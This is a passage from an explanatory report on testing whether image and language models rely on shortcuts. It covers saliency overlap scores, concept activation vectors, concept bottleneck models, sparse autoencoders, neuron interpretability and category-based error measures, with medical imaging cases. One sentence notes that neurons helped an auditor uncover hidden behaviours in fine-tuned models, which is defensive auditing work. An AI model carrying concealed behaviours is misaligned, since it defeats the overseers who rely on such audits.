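The model seems to use almost nothing but the object when the cut-off is strict, and most of the object plus much else when it is lenient. Boggust and colleagues saw the same tendency in photographs of vehicles, where stricter cut-offs raised saliency coverage and lowered the other two scores.

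For gradient maps, they kept pixels more than one standard deviation above the image's mean saliency, and for LIME they kept the five patches that contributed most to the prediction. For text, they added words in order of importance until the model could make its prediction from those words alone with 85% confidence. The text rule has the advantage that the model's behaviour determines how many words to keep. A rule such as "the top 25% of pixels" fixes the amount beforehand, so the scores depend partly on the size of the object. This does little harm with medical images whose marked regions are all similar in size, but it distorts comparisons between a photograph of a distant moped and a close-up of a dog.

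The saliency method also affects the score, since methods that highlight smooth blobs often score higher than those that highlight scattered pixels. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one cut-off rule. An evaluator comparing two models has to choose both before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to find a combination that favours either model.

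### Eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues combine each item's scores with whether the model's answer was correct, which gives eight patterns. Averaging the scores over a whole dataset would hide most of what can be learned from them. The examples come from an ImageNet classifier explained with LIME.

| Answer | Scores | Name of the pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High IoU | Human aligned | A trailer truck, recognised from nearly every pixel in its box |
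| Correct | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | A tractor, recognised from its tyre |
| Correct | Low IoU | Sufficient context | A snowmobile, recognised from the rider's helmet |
| Correct | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | A streetcar, recognised from the car and the tracks |
| Wrong | High IoU | Confuser | A moped, classified as a motor scooter from the vehicle itself |
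| Wrong | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Insufficient subset | A shopping cart with two dogs in it, classified as a whippet from the dogs' faces |
| Wrong | Low IoU | Distractor | A moped in front of a church, classified as a church from the dome |
| Wrong | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context confusion | A trailer truck beside a field, classified as a harvester from the truck and the field |

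An evaluator looking for shortcuts would start with the sufficient context pattern, because it contains the correct answers that did not depend on the marked object. If a model had learned to call every lesion with a sticker benign, its correct answers on those lesions would fall into this pattern. The pattern also occurs in text. One model correctly predicted that a beer reviewer disliked the aroma, but it relied on the word "zilch", which the reviewer had written about the taste. Reviewers who dislike one aspect of a beer tend to dislike the others, so this kind of cue often leads to the right answer.

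The overlap patterns do not separate shortcuts from fair evidence, because a box does not show what a model may fairly use outside it. In an example from *Shared Interest*, a person may need to see the player or the rink to recognize a small black object as a hockey puck.

Several of the wrong answers may also be due to the labels rather than the model. ImageNet is known for ambiguous labels, such as moped and motor scooter, and for photographs that contain several objects but carry one label. There were whippets in the shopping cart and a church behind the moped. Someone has to check the labels before counting such items against a model.

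The patterns can also overlap. IoU is never higher than the lower of the other two scores. A photograph with a saliency coverage of 1.0 and a ground truth coverage of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.05, so it fits both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context", although relying on a small part of the object is a much milder problem than ignoring the object. No fixed value separates high scores from low ones. Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing the boundaries from the distribution of scores, so the number of items in each pattern depends on the analyst as well as the model.

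### The dermatologist and the melanoma classifier

Boggust and colleagues tried the method with a dermatologist who had to decide whether to trust a melanoma classifier. They used photographs from a public competition, the ISIC 2016 Challenge, which come with a label (malignant or benign) and an outline of each lesion. The outline served as *G*, and LIME's top five patches served as *S*. The researchers trained the classifier, a standard image network, from scratch in four passes through the training photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign lesions, was 0.822.

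The session lasted 30 minutes. The researchers showed photographs from each pattern in turn, asked open questions and let the dermatologist choose what to look at next. The dermatologist first saw malignant lesions that the model had recognised from the lesion itself, and remarked that "obviously it does a pretty good job". The dermatologist was somewhat concerned by photographs in which the model had used only part of a lesion, because the unused part sometimes contained signs of cancer.

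The dermatologist then reviewed correct answers with almost no overlap. One screen showed ten benign lesions, all classified correctly and all with overlap scores of zero. In nine of them, a purple, green or blue artefact lay beside the lesion, and LIME mostly highlighted the artefacts. In this dataset, such artefacts appeared only next to benign lesions, like the stickers in the invented example of Models A and B. The dermatologist was willing to overlook a few such cases but found too many, and said, "I would discard the model."

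Boggust told MIT News that the dermatologist was able to decide confidently "in about half an hour" whether to deploy the model. That is an advantage over looking through photographs at random, which might never have shown how often the artefacts mattered. But the session involved only one dermatologist and one model, and the researchers who designed the method also trained the model and ran the session. No second dermatologist judged the same model without the scores, and nobody tested the verdict against malignant lesions with the artefacts beside them. The session is evidence that a doctor can reach a firm decision quickly with this method. Finding out whether such decisions are usually right would take many doctors and many models, including some good models.

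The second session lasted 45 minutes and was with a machine-learning researcher who had helped invent a saliency method for text. The method looks for a minimal set of words from which a model can still make its prediction. The researcher had already evaluated it on beer reviews by skimming a long unsorted file. With the reviews sorted by pattern, the researcher soon saw that most of the selected words lay inside the sentences people had marked, as hoped. The researcher also saw that the model sometimes needed only the word "beautiful" to predict a high rating for appearance, although people also use that word to describe a beer's taste. Among the correct predictions with no overlap, the researcher found reviews that people had marked wrongly or incompletely, which the earlier analysis had missed.

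Evaluators can also use the scores without any existing annotations. In a third demonstration, the user marks part of a photograph, and the software finds which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have saliency maps that best match the mark. When the researchers marked a man's hat, the best matches were sombrero, cowboy hat and bonnet. When they marked his hand, the best matches were cleaver, notebook and space bar. ImageNet has no class for hands, so the network had apparently learned to associate hands with things that people hold or touch. A photograph of a cleaver lying on a table, with no hand in view, would be a good test of how much the network depends on hands to recognize cleavers.

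### Overlap scores for text

For text, DeYoung and colleagues had proposed similar scores in *ERASER*. The simplest compares individual words. If a model selects eight words, people marked ten, and five are the same, precision is 5/8 and recall is 5/10. These are saliency coverage and ground truth coverage under older names. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

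which here is 0.56.

Another score compares whole passages. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage selected by the model as a match if its IoU with some marked passage is above 0.5, then calculate F1 from the matches. They do not require exact agreement because one extra word rarely changes the meaning of a passage.

The two scores can rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a network that first selects words from a film review and then judges the review from those words alone, so there is little doubt about which words it used. They trained one version on the words people had marked and another only on whether the reviews were positive.

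| Version | F1 by passage | F1 by word |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on people's marks | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Trained without them | 0.012 | 0.322 |

The version trained without marks was probably selecting scattered words, many of them in passages that people had marked, but seldom enough to cover half a passage. It judged the reviews about as well as the version trained with marks (0.920 against 0.914). More generally, DeYoung and colleagues found no strong connection between matching people's marks and getting the answers right. On a task about how two sentences are related, two models matched people's words almost equally well (0.692 and 0.701) but scored 0.917 and 0.733 on the answers.

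For models that give every word a continuous score, *ERASER* tries every cut-off, plots precision against recall, and reports the area under the curve. DeYoung and colleagues also calculated this area for random word scores, and the results show that similar areas can mean very different things on different datasets. On a set of short common-sense questions, LIME reached 0.544, while random scores reached 0.594. People had marked a large part of each question, so almost any ranking did well. On long Wikipedia passages, random scores reached only 0.074, while attention weights, which are numbers the network assigns to words while processing the text, reached 0.525, about seven times as high.

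### Overlap scores in medical imaging

Overlap scores have become common in medical imaging, where specialists have outlined disease in several public collections of scans. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 set the cut-off differently. *LMeRAN*, a chest X-ray model, uses a fixed value of 0.4 on the heatmap's scale. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) finds the cut-off that gives the highest IoU for each disease on a separate set of X-rays, then applies it to the test images. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) picks the best cut-off for each brain scan by comparing the heatmap with the true outline of the tumour. Even so, the average IoU was between 0.155 and 0.259, depending on the saliency method. A new patient's scan would have no outline to tune against, so these figures are better than anyone could get in use.

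The saliency method can make a larger difference than that. *A novel hybrid transformer-based framework (H-ConvNeXt–Swin) to classify brain tumors using MRI* reports that the same model's overlap with radiologists' marks was 85.7% using Grad-CAM, 49.4% using plain saliency maps and 34.6% using a more elaborate gradient method. Chance in training also affects the overlap. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that both accuracy and IoU varied substantially when the same chest X-ray models were trained five times from different random starting weights. A small difference in overlap between two models may therefore disappear if the developers retrain them.

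In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) used two definitions of overlap that gave opposite impressions. They trained three networks to detect bone tumours and compared the heatmaps with experts' outlines on 384 X-rays with tumours. For one score, they calculated the IoU between the outline and the 15% of pixels with the highest saliency. For the other, they counted an X-ray as a success if at least one pixel inside the tumour reached half of the heatmap's maximum.

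| Network | Accuracy | IoU, Grad-CAM | X-rays with some overlap, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 83.3% | 0.091 | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3% | 0.092 | 79.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.9% | 0.071 | 23.7% |

The same heatmaps look poor by IoU (0.09) and good by overlap rate (79%). The IoU is low largely because the tumours are small relative to the highlighted area. About two thirds of them covered no more than 2.1% of the X-ray. If the highlighted set always covers 15%, the best possible IoU for a tumour covering 2.1% is 0.021/0.15, or 0.14, and it is lower for smaller tumours. The overlap rate is easy to score well on, since one warm pixel at the edge of the tumour is enough. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* reports IoU values of 0.52 to 0.57 for most of its methods, but its reference was the whole of the lungs,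 a far larger target. The higher values therefore don't show that its models are more sensible than the bone tumour networks.

The most accurate of the three networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had the lowest overlap by both measures. Jones Ortega and colleagues chose EfficientNet-B3 for the next stage of their study, which combined a classifier with a separate tumour detector, because its heatmaps overlapped the tumours much more often. EfficientNet-B3 missed 82 of the 384 tumours, while ConvNeXt-Tiny missed 65. The researchers say that overlap does not establish that an explanation is faithful or that a model is clinically reliable. If so, overlap was a weak reason to prefer the network that missed more tumours, at least without first checking whether ConvNeXt-Tiny was using a shortcut.

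Better baselines make such numbers easier to interpret. *AtomEx* (2026) reduces every method's heatmap to the same area before comparing them, and also scores a plain box in the centre of the X-ray. For fluid around the lungs, four methods had an IoU between 0.21 and 0.25, which is 2.5 to 3 times the score of the centred box. *LEMON* (2026) moves the radiologist's mark to random positions without changing its shape and scores the heatmap again. It also calculates IoU over a range of cut-offs, so the result doesn't depend on a single one. Having experts estimate the overlap by eye is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, raters pictured the regions they would look at and then judged how well a heatmap matched them. They reported strong agreement in 74.7% of cases, but nobody can recompute the scores because the raters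 didn't mark those regions. Seeing the heatmap may also have influenced what they pictured.

The most useful baseline is human performance. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how often a heatmap's most salient point fell inside the region radiologists had outlined. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, Grad-CAM heatmaps hit the region 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit it 88.8% of the time.

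Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether an individual answer is more likely to be right when its heatmap looks sensible. They used the whole chest as the reference instead of an outlined lesion, because a false alarm has no lesion to outline. They then calculated what they call anatomical enrichment, the share of the saliency that falls in the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of an X-ray and receives 90% of the saliency, enrichment is 1.5. Evenly spread saliency gives 1, however much of the image the chest fills.

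They trained the models on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to detect. For the convolutional network, the table shows how well two measures distinguish correct findings from false alarms, given as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second column uses enrichment, and the third uses the model's confidence, meaning how far its output exceeded the threshold for reporting the finding.

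| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

At the two American hospitals, enrichment predicted the network's errors no better than chance. In Hanoi it was somewhat predictive, but less so than confidence. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector fitted at the NIH made the detector slightly worse in Hanoi. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but less often in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from differences between the hospitals in which diseases the network reported and how often it was wrong about each.

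Enrichment is a coarse measure, but it would still have revealed a model that relied on lettering at the edge of the image. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reported findings had an enrichment below 1. The other errors arose inside the chest, where the network had found strong evidence for a disease the patient did not have. A heatmap can show where that evidence was, but explaining the error requires knowing what the network detected there.

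## Testing whether the model uses concepts that people can name

To find out what a network detected in the part of an image highlighted by a heatmap, evaluators have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The network computes these in layers, each from the layer before. In a later layer, some combination of activations may be reliably higher for striped things, such as zebras, than for everything else, even though no single pixel in a photograph of a zebra is striped.

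### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to score how much a class depends on a concept that the evaluator chooses. They call it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" it works like this:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. For one class, Kim and colleagues managed with 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
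2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped set, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each zebra photograph *x*, calculate how fast the zebra score *h* would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction *v*. This is the directional derivative, *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*x*) · *v*, where ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations.
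5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.
6. Repeat with many sets of random photographs, typically 500, and test whether the average share differs from 0.5.

Suppose *S*(*x*) is positive for 180 of 200 zebra photographs. The TCAV score is then 180/200, or 0.90, so a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the photographs. The TCAV score doesn't measure how much stripes contribute to the decision, because it uses only the sign of *S*(*x*) and not its size. A network in which stripes barely matter can therefore get the same 0.90 as one in which they determine the answer.

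The 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The photographs aren't independent tests like coin tosses, for which 180 out of 200 would rule out chance. They all share one direction *v*, and the gradient may be similar from one zebra to the next. In a layer where the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is identical for every photograph, so any direction, even a meaningless one, scores either 0 or 1. A meaningless vector might score 0.90 with one set of random photographs and 0.15 with the next, averaging about 0.5 over many sets. This is why the procedure needs step 6. Kim and colleagues found that "dotted" sometimes scored high for zebras in one layer of an image network, but that result didn't hold up when they repeated the test, while the result for "striped" did. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which is the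 kind of cue that Singla and Feizi's method can miss.

To test the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture. The reliability of the captions varied between networks. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each had depended on the caption. The TCAV scores matched these results. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. The researchers then showed saliency maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers. The workers correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This was an easy case for TCAV because examples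 of captions and cucumbers are simple to collect separately.

The results were less clear-cut for a medical model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a sign more typical of grade 2, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

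### A concept can be present without being used

The classifier in step 3 is a probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from another model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model being tested may not use that information to compute its answer.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, *a*₁, which is high when there are stripes, and *a*₂, which is high when there is grass. The zebra score is 3*a*₁. A probe could detect grass perfectly from *a*₂, but grass has no effect on the score. The directional derivative of the score reflects this, since it is 3 in the direction of stripes, (1, 0), and 0 in the direction of grass, (0, 1).

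The test detects this only if the examples of grass are well chosen. If every photograph in the grass set also happened to show a zebra, both activations would be higher in that set than in the random photographs, and the classifier would learn a direction about halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). The derivative in that direction is 3 × 0.71, or 2.1. Grass would then score 1.0 for zebras on every repetition, because changing the random photographs doesn't separate grass from zebras. Kim and colleagues found a milder case. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. Someone testing whether a melanoma classifier relies on stickers should therefore collect photographs of stickers beside malignant lesions, beside benign ones and on bare skin.

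Detecting a concept inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, whether the finding is alarming or reassuring. A probe that detects a patient's sex in a chest X-ray model doesn't show that the model diagnoses by sex, and a probe that detects fluid in the lungs doesn't show that the model is right for the right reasons. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even a direction that predicts a concept well doesn't show how to change that concept alone inside the network, so it is hard to test whether the answer depends on it.

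### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues avoid that difficulty by building the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model has a concept stage, *g*, which predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the input *x*, and an answer stage, *f*, which uses only those predictions to produce the output, *f*(*g*(*x*)).

In an invented example, the concept stage scores a knee X-ray 2 for bone spurs and 1 for joint narrowing. The answer stage adds half the spur score to the narrowing score to get an arthritis grade of 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1. The change corrects the answer and shows how much the model relied on the spur score.

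Koh and colleagues built such models to grade real knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten signs that radiologists assess. The typical error (root mean square) was about 0.42 grades for the better bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the constraint did not reduce accuracy. Replacing two predicted concepts with the recorded values reduced the error to about 0.3. The study simulated these corrections from the dataset's labels, and a radiologist working with the model might correct it less well. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, the bottleneck models were wrong 20–24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

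The bottleneck also gave some protection against using the background as a shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network was wrong on 63% of the test photographs and the bottleneck models on 48–50%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well. The bottleneck models still made at least twice as many errors on these photographs as on the originals.

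A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage. Suppose a skin-lesion model outputs 0.93 for "irregular border" when the border is irregular, but 0.91 when there is also a sticker in the photograph. A doctor would read both numbers as "yes", but the answer stage could use the difference to detect stickers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that leakage undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of correcting them. A doctor who changes 0.91 to 1 also erases the hidden signal, and the answer may get worse. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues found that giving one model the true concept values slightly increased its errors. They had trained both of its stages together, with much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts. An evaluator can run the same check on any bottleneck model,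 and should suspect leakage if true concepts make it less accurate.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding the concept scores to yes or no, or by training the answer stage on people's concept labels so that it never learns from the concept stage's decimal scores. On the birds, the second method raised the error rate to 24%, from 20% when the stages were trained together.

Even without leakage, a score called "wing colour" may not come from the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels could be one cause. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attributes, so the network had to output "black wings" even for a crow whose wings were out of view. It could only do so by recognising the crow from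 something else.

Developers don't always have to label every training image with its concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that converts one layer of an existing network using a small labelled subset. Other developers use a language model to propose the concepts and an image-and-text model to score each image for those concepts. This saves specialists' time, but somebody then has to check that the image-and-text model recognises concepts such as a bone spur.

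### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and bottleneck models require someone to name the concept first, so neither is likely to reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use mostly on language models, produce candidate concepts without a predefined list. They are based on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has activations by storing features as overlapping directions.

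A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rebuilds a layer's activations, *x*, from a much longer list of numbers, *z*, most of which are zero:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*.

Each *d* is a direction that stands for one feature, each *z* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

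A sparse autoencoder's training loss penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations in the layer, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

The features come without names. To label one, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 passages that activated it strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave the description to a second copy of the language model along with 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked which ones did. If the copy gets 87 right, the feature scores 0.87. A high score means the description fits, but not that the feature matches a category people use, since an odd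 but accurate description would score just as well.

Sparse probing compares the features with human concepts more directly. Researchers take texts that people have labelled, such as positive and negative reviews, and find the feature whose average activity differs most between the two groups. They then measure how well that feature alone sorts the texts. Both tests measure whether a concept is present in the features. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

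Korznikov and colleagues ran all three tests on ordinary autoencoders and on baselines they had prevented from learning properly by holding part of each at or near its random starting values.

| Test | Trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One feature identifies a human concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing changes only the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

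The most successful baseline was only partly random. Its directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started, so it could still learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, although one such autoencoder still matched its trained counterpart on sparse probing. So training does achieve something, but a good score on these tests is poor evidence of it, because with tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

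In another experiment, the researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. If real models are similar, an evaluator could read every label and still miss a shortcut that the model uses on only a few inputs.

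Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One test, which is close to what a release evaluator would want, trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the autoencoder features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On some autoencoders the score got worse as training went on, when it should have improved. Chanin advises against using this test.

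The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing based on the work of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They compared probes that use autoencoder features with probes that use the activations directly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as telling whether a headline was on the front page. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data. Including autoencoder probes among the candidates made the test results slightly worse on average. It also didn't help when there were few examples or the two classes were unequal in size. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, logistic regression on the activations generally did better than the autoencoder probes.

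The labels did help explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which was about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024. The gain is small, but a probe on unlabelled activations doesn't suggest this kind of repair.

### Reading single neurons

Many researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Work from 2026 challenges that view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable.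 Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

Cammarata calls the 90% figure a rough pointer, because it depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". People can understand that neuron once they know its history, but no one would list what it detects as a concept in a human reference.

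*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, reports that written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines also did well on a similar test, so this figure alone proves little. In a better test of whether a description captures what the neuron contributes to the model, Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and then substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the reversible damage. This applies to strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

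The inputs that activate a neuron do not always show what it contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in a Llama model that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but an automated description of its inputs did not mention John. When neurons were judged by their contributions, they added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

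Even when people can interpret each neuron, a model can use too many for them to examine. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or part of one) to limit the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still preparing a study to test the 90% figure.

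In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons needed no labelled examples, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

### Choosing a method

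All of these methods need access to a model's activations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, note that companies often keep the activations of the most powerful models private. A hospital that buys such a model as an online service would therefore have to ask the developer for the results. Developers already include some measurements of their models' internals in pre-release reports. For an evaluator who has access, the choice of method depends mostly on what they already suspect.

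| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The model is finished, and the evaluator suspects a particular cue and can collect examples of it | Concept activation vectors |
| Nobody has built the model yet, specialists agree on the relevant signs, and users will check individual answers | A concept bottleneck model, with a test for leakage |
| The evaluator wants to know whether a model contains certain information, such as a patient's sex | A plain probe |
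| Nobody knows what cue to look for | Autoencoder features or single neurons |

In the last situation, a label such as "ruler" or "hospital name" is only a hypothesis about what the model uses. The evaluator still has to change the ruler or the name in some inputs and see whether the answers change.

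## Checking whether the model's mistakes follow human categories

An evaluator who can't see a model's activations can still learn about the model from its mistakes. If an image classifier labels a photograph of an oak "palm", it has the species wrong but has probably recognized a tree. If it labels the oak "shark", it has missed everything a person would use to identify the tree. The error rate counts the two mistakes equally, although their consequences can differ. Boggust and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. A car whose software mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still behave sensibly, because drivers treat the two alike, but software that mistook a truck for the sky has caused accidents.

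*Abstraction Alignment* measures how much of a model's uncertainty stays within human categories. The method needs only the model's output probabilities and a category tree, such as WordNet or the International Classification of Diseases.

### Adding up probabilities in a category tree

Most classifiers output a probability for every class they know. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 100 classes in 20 broader categories of five, so "oak", "maple" and "palm" all belong to "trees". Boggust and colleagues match each class to its place in the tree and give it the model's probability. Then, starting from the most specific level, they add each value to the category above. The total for "trees" is the model's confidence that the photograph shows a tree of any kind. (They call the structure a graph, because a concept may belong to more than one category.)

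In their example, the model splits its probabilities roughly 60/20/20 on each of three photographs. The simplified version below uses an exact split and some invented classes.

| Classes with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | Totals by category | Entropy by class | Entropy by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, palm | Trees 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Whale, dolphin, shark | Aquatic mammals 0.8, fish 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
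| Elephant, mushroom, mouse | Three categories with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. For probabilities *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −(*v*₁ ln *v*₁ + *v*₂ ln *v*₂ + …),

which is 0 when one option has all the probability. Here it starts at 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or 0.95 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Judged by class, the model is equally unsure about all three photographs. Judged by category, it is certain that the first shows a tree, fairly sure that the second shows an aquatic mammal, and as lost as before on the third.

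### Three measures

Abstraction match is the average fall in entropy from a specific level to a more general one. Over *N* items,

*M* = (1/*N*) Σ (*H* at the specific level − *H* at the general level).

The three photographs contribute 0.95, 0.45 and 0, so *M* is 0.47. Reporting the fall as a percentage of the starting entropy, here 100%, 47% and 0%, is safer because developers can change *M* by adjusting temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. If they sharpened 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, the oak's contribution to *M* would drop from 0.95 to 0.60, but its percentage would still be 100%.

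Subgraph preference compares two parts of the tree, *A* and *B*. It is the share of items for which the highest value in *A* exceeds the highest value in *B*:

*P*(*A*, *B*) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[max in *A* > max in *B*],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator can use it to test whether a model prefers specific answers to general ones.

Concept co-confusion picks out pairs of concepts that share the model's probability. For concepts *k* and *l*,

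*C*(*k*, *l*) = Σ *H*(*v*ₖ, *v*ₗ) / Σ *H*(0.5, 0.5).

On a single item, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give a score of 0.97, while 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.47. The formula can mislead when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. For example, 0.6 and 0 give 0.44, even though the second concept has no probability at all. Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 would fix that case, but it would also give the maximum score to two concepts with a probability of 0.001 each. An evaluator should check the probabilities before treating a high score as confusion.

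### Photographs, professions and hospital codes

Boggust and colleagues first applied the measures to a small image network with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On nearly half of the test photographs, the network was confident either in one class or in one broader category. Those photographs accounted for only 18% of its mistakes, so most of its mistakes weren't confusions within a category, such as oak for palm. On almost a quarter of the photographs, the network gave weight to at least four unrelated concepts, and these photographs accounted for half of its mistakes. It was therefore wrong about one time in eight on the first group and two times in three on the second. Some of that difference has little to do with categories, because the first group includes every photograph on which the network was confident in a single class.

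For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the uncertainty disappeared when these classes were grouped as "people". Little of it disappeared for the classes in "vehicles 2", but humans would struggle with that category too. CIFAR-100 allows exactly five classes per category, so its makers had to divide vehicles into two arbitrary groups.

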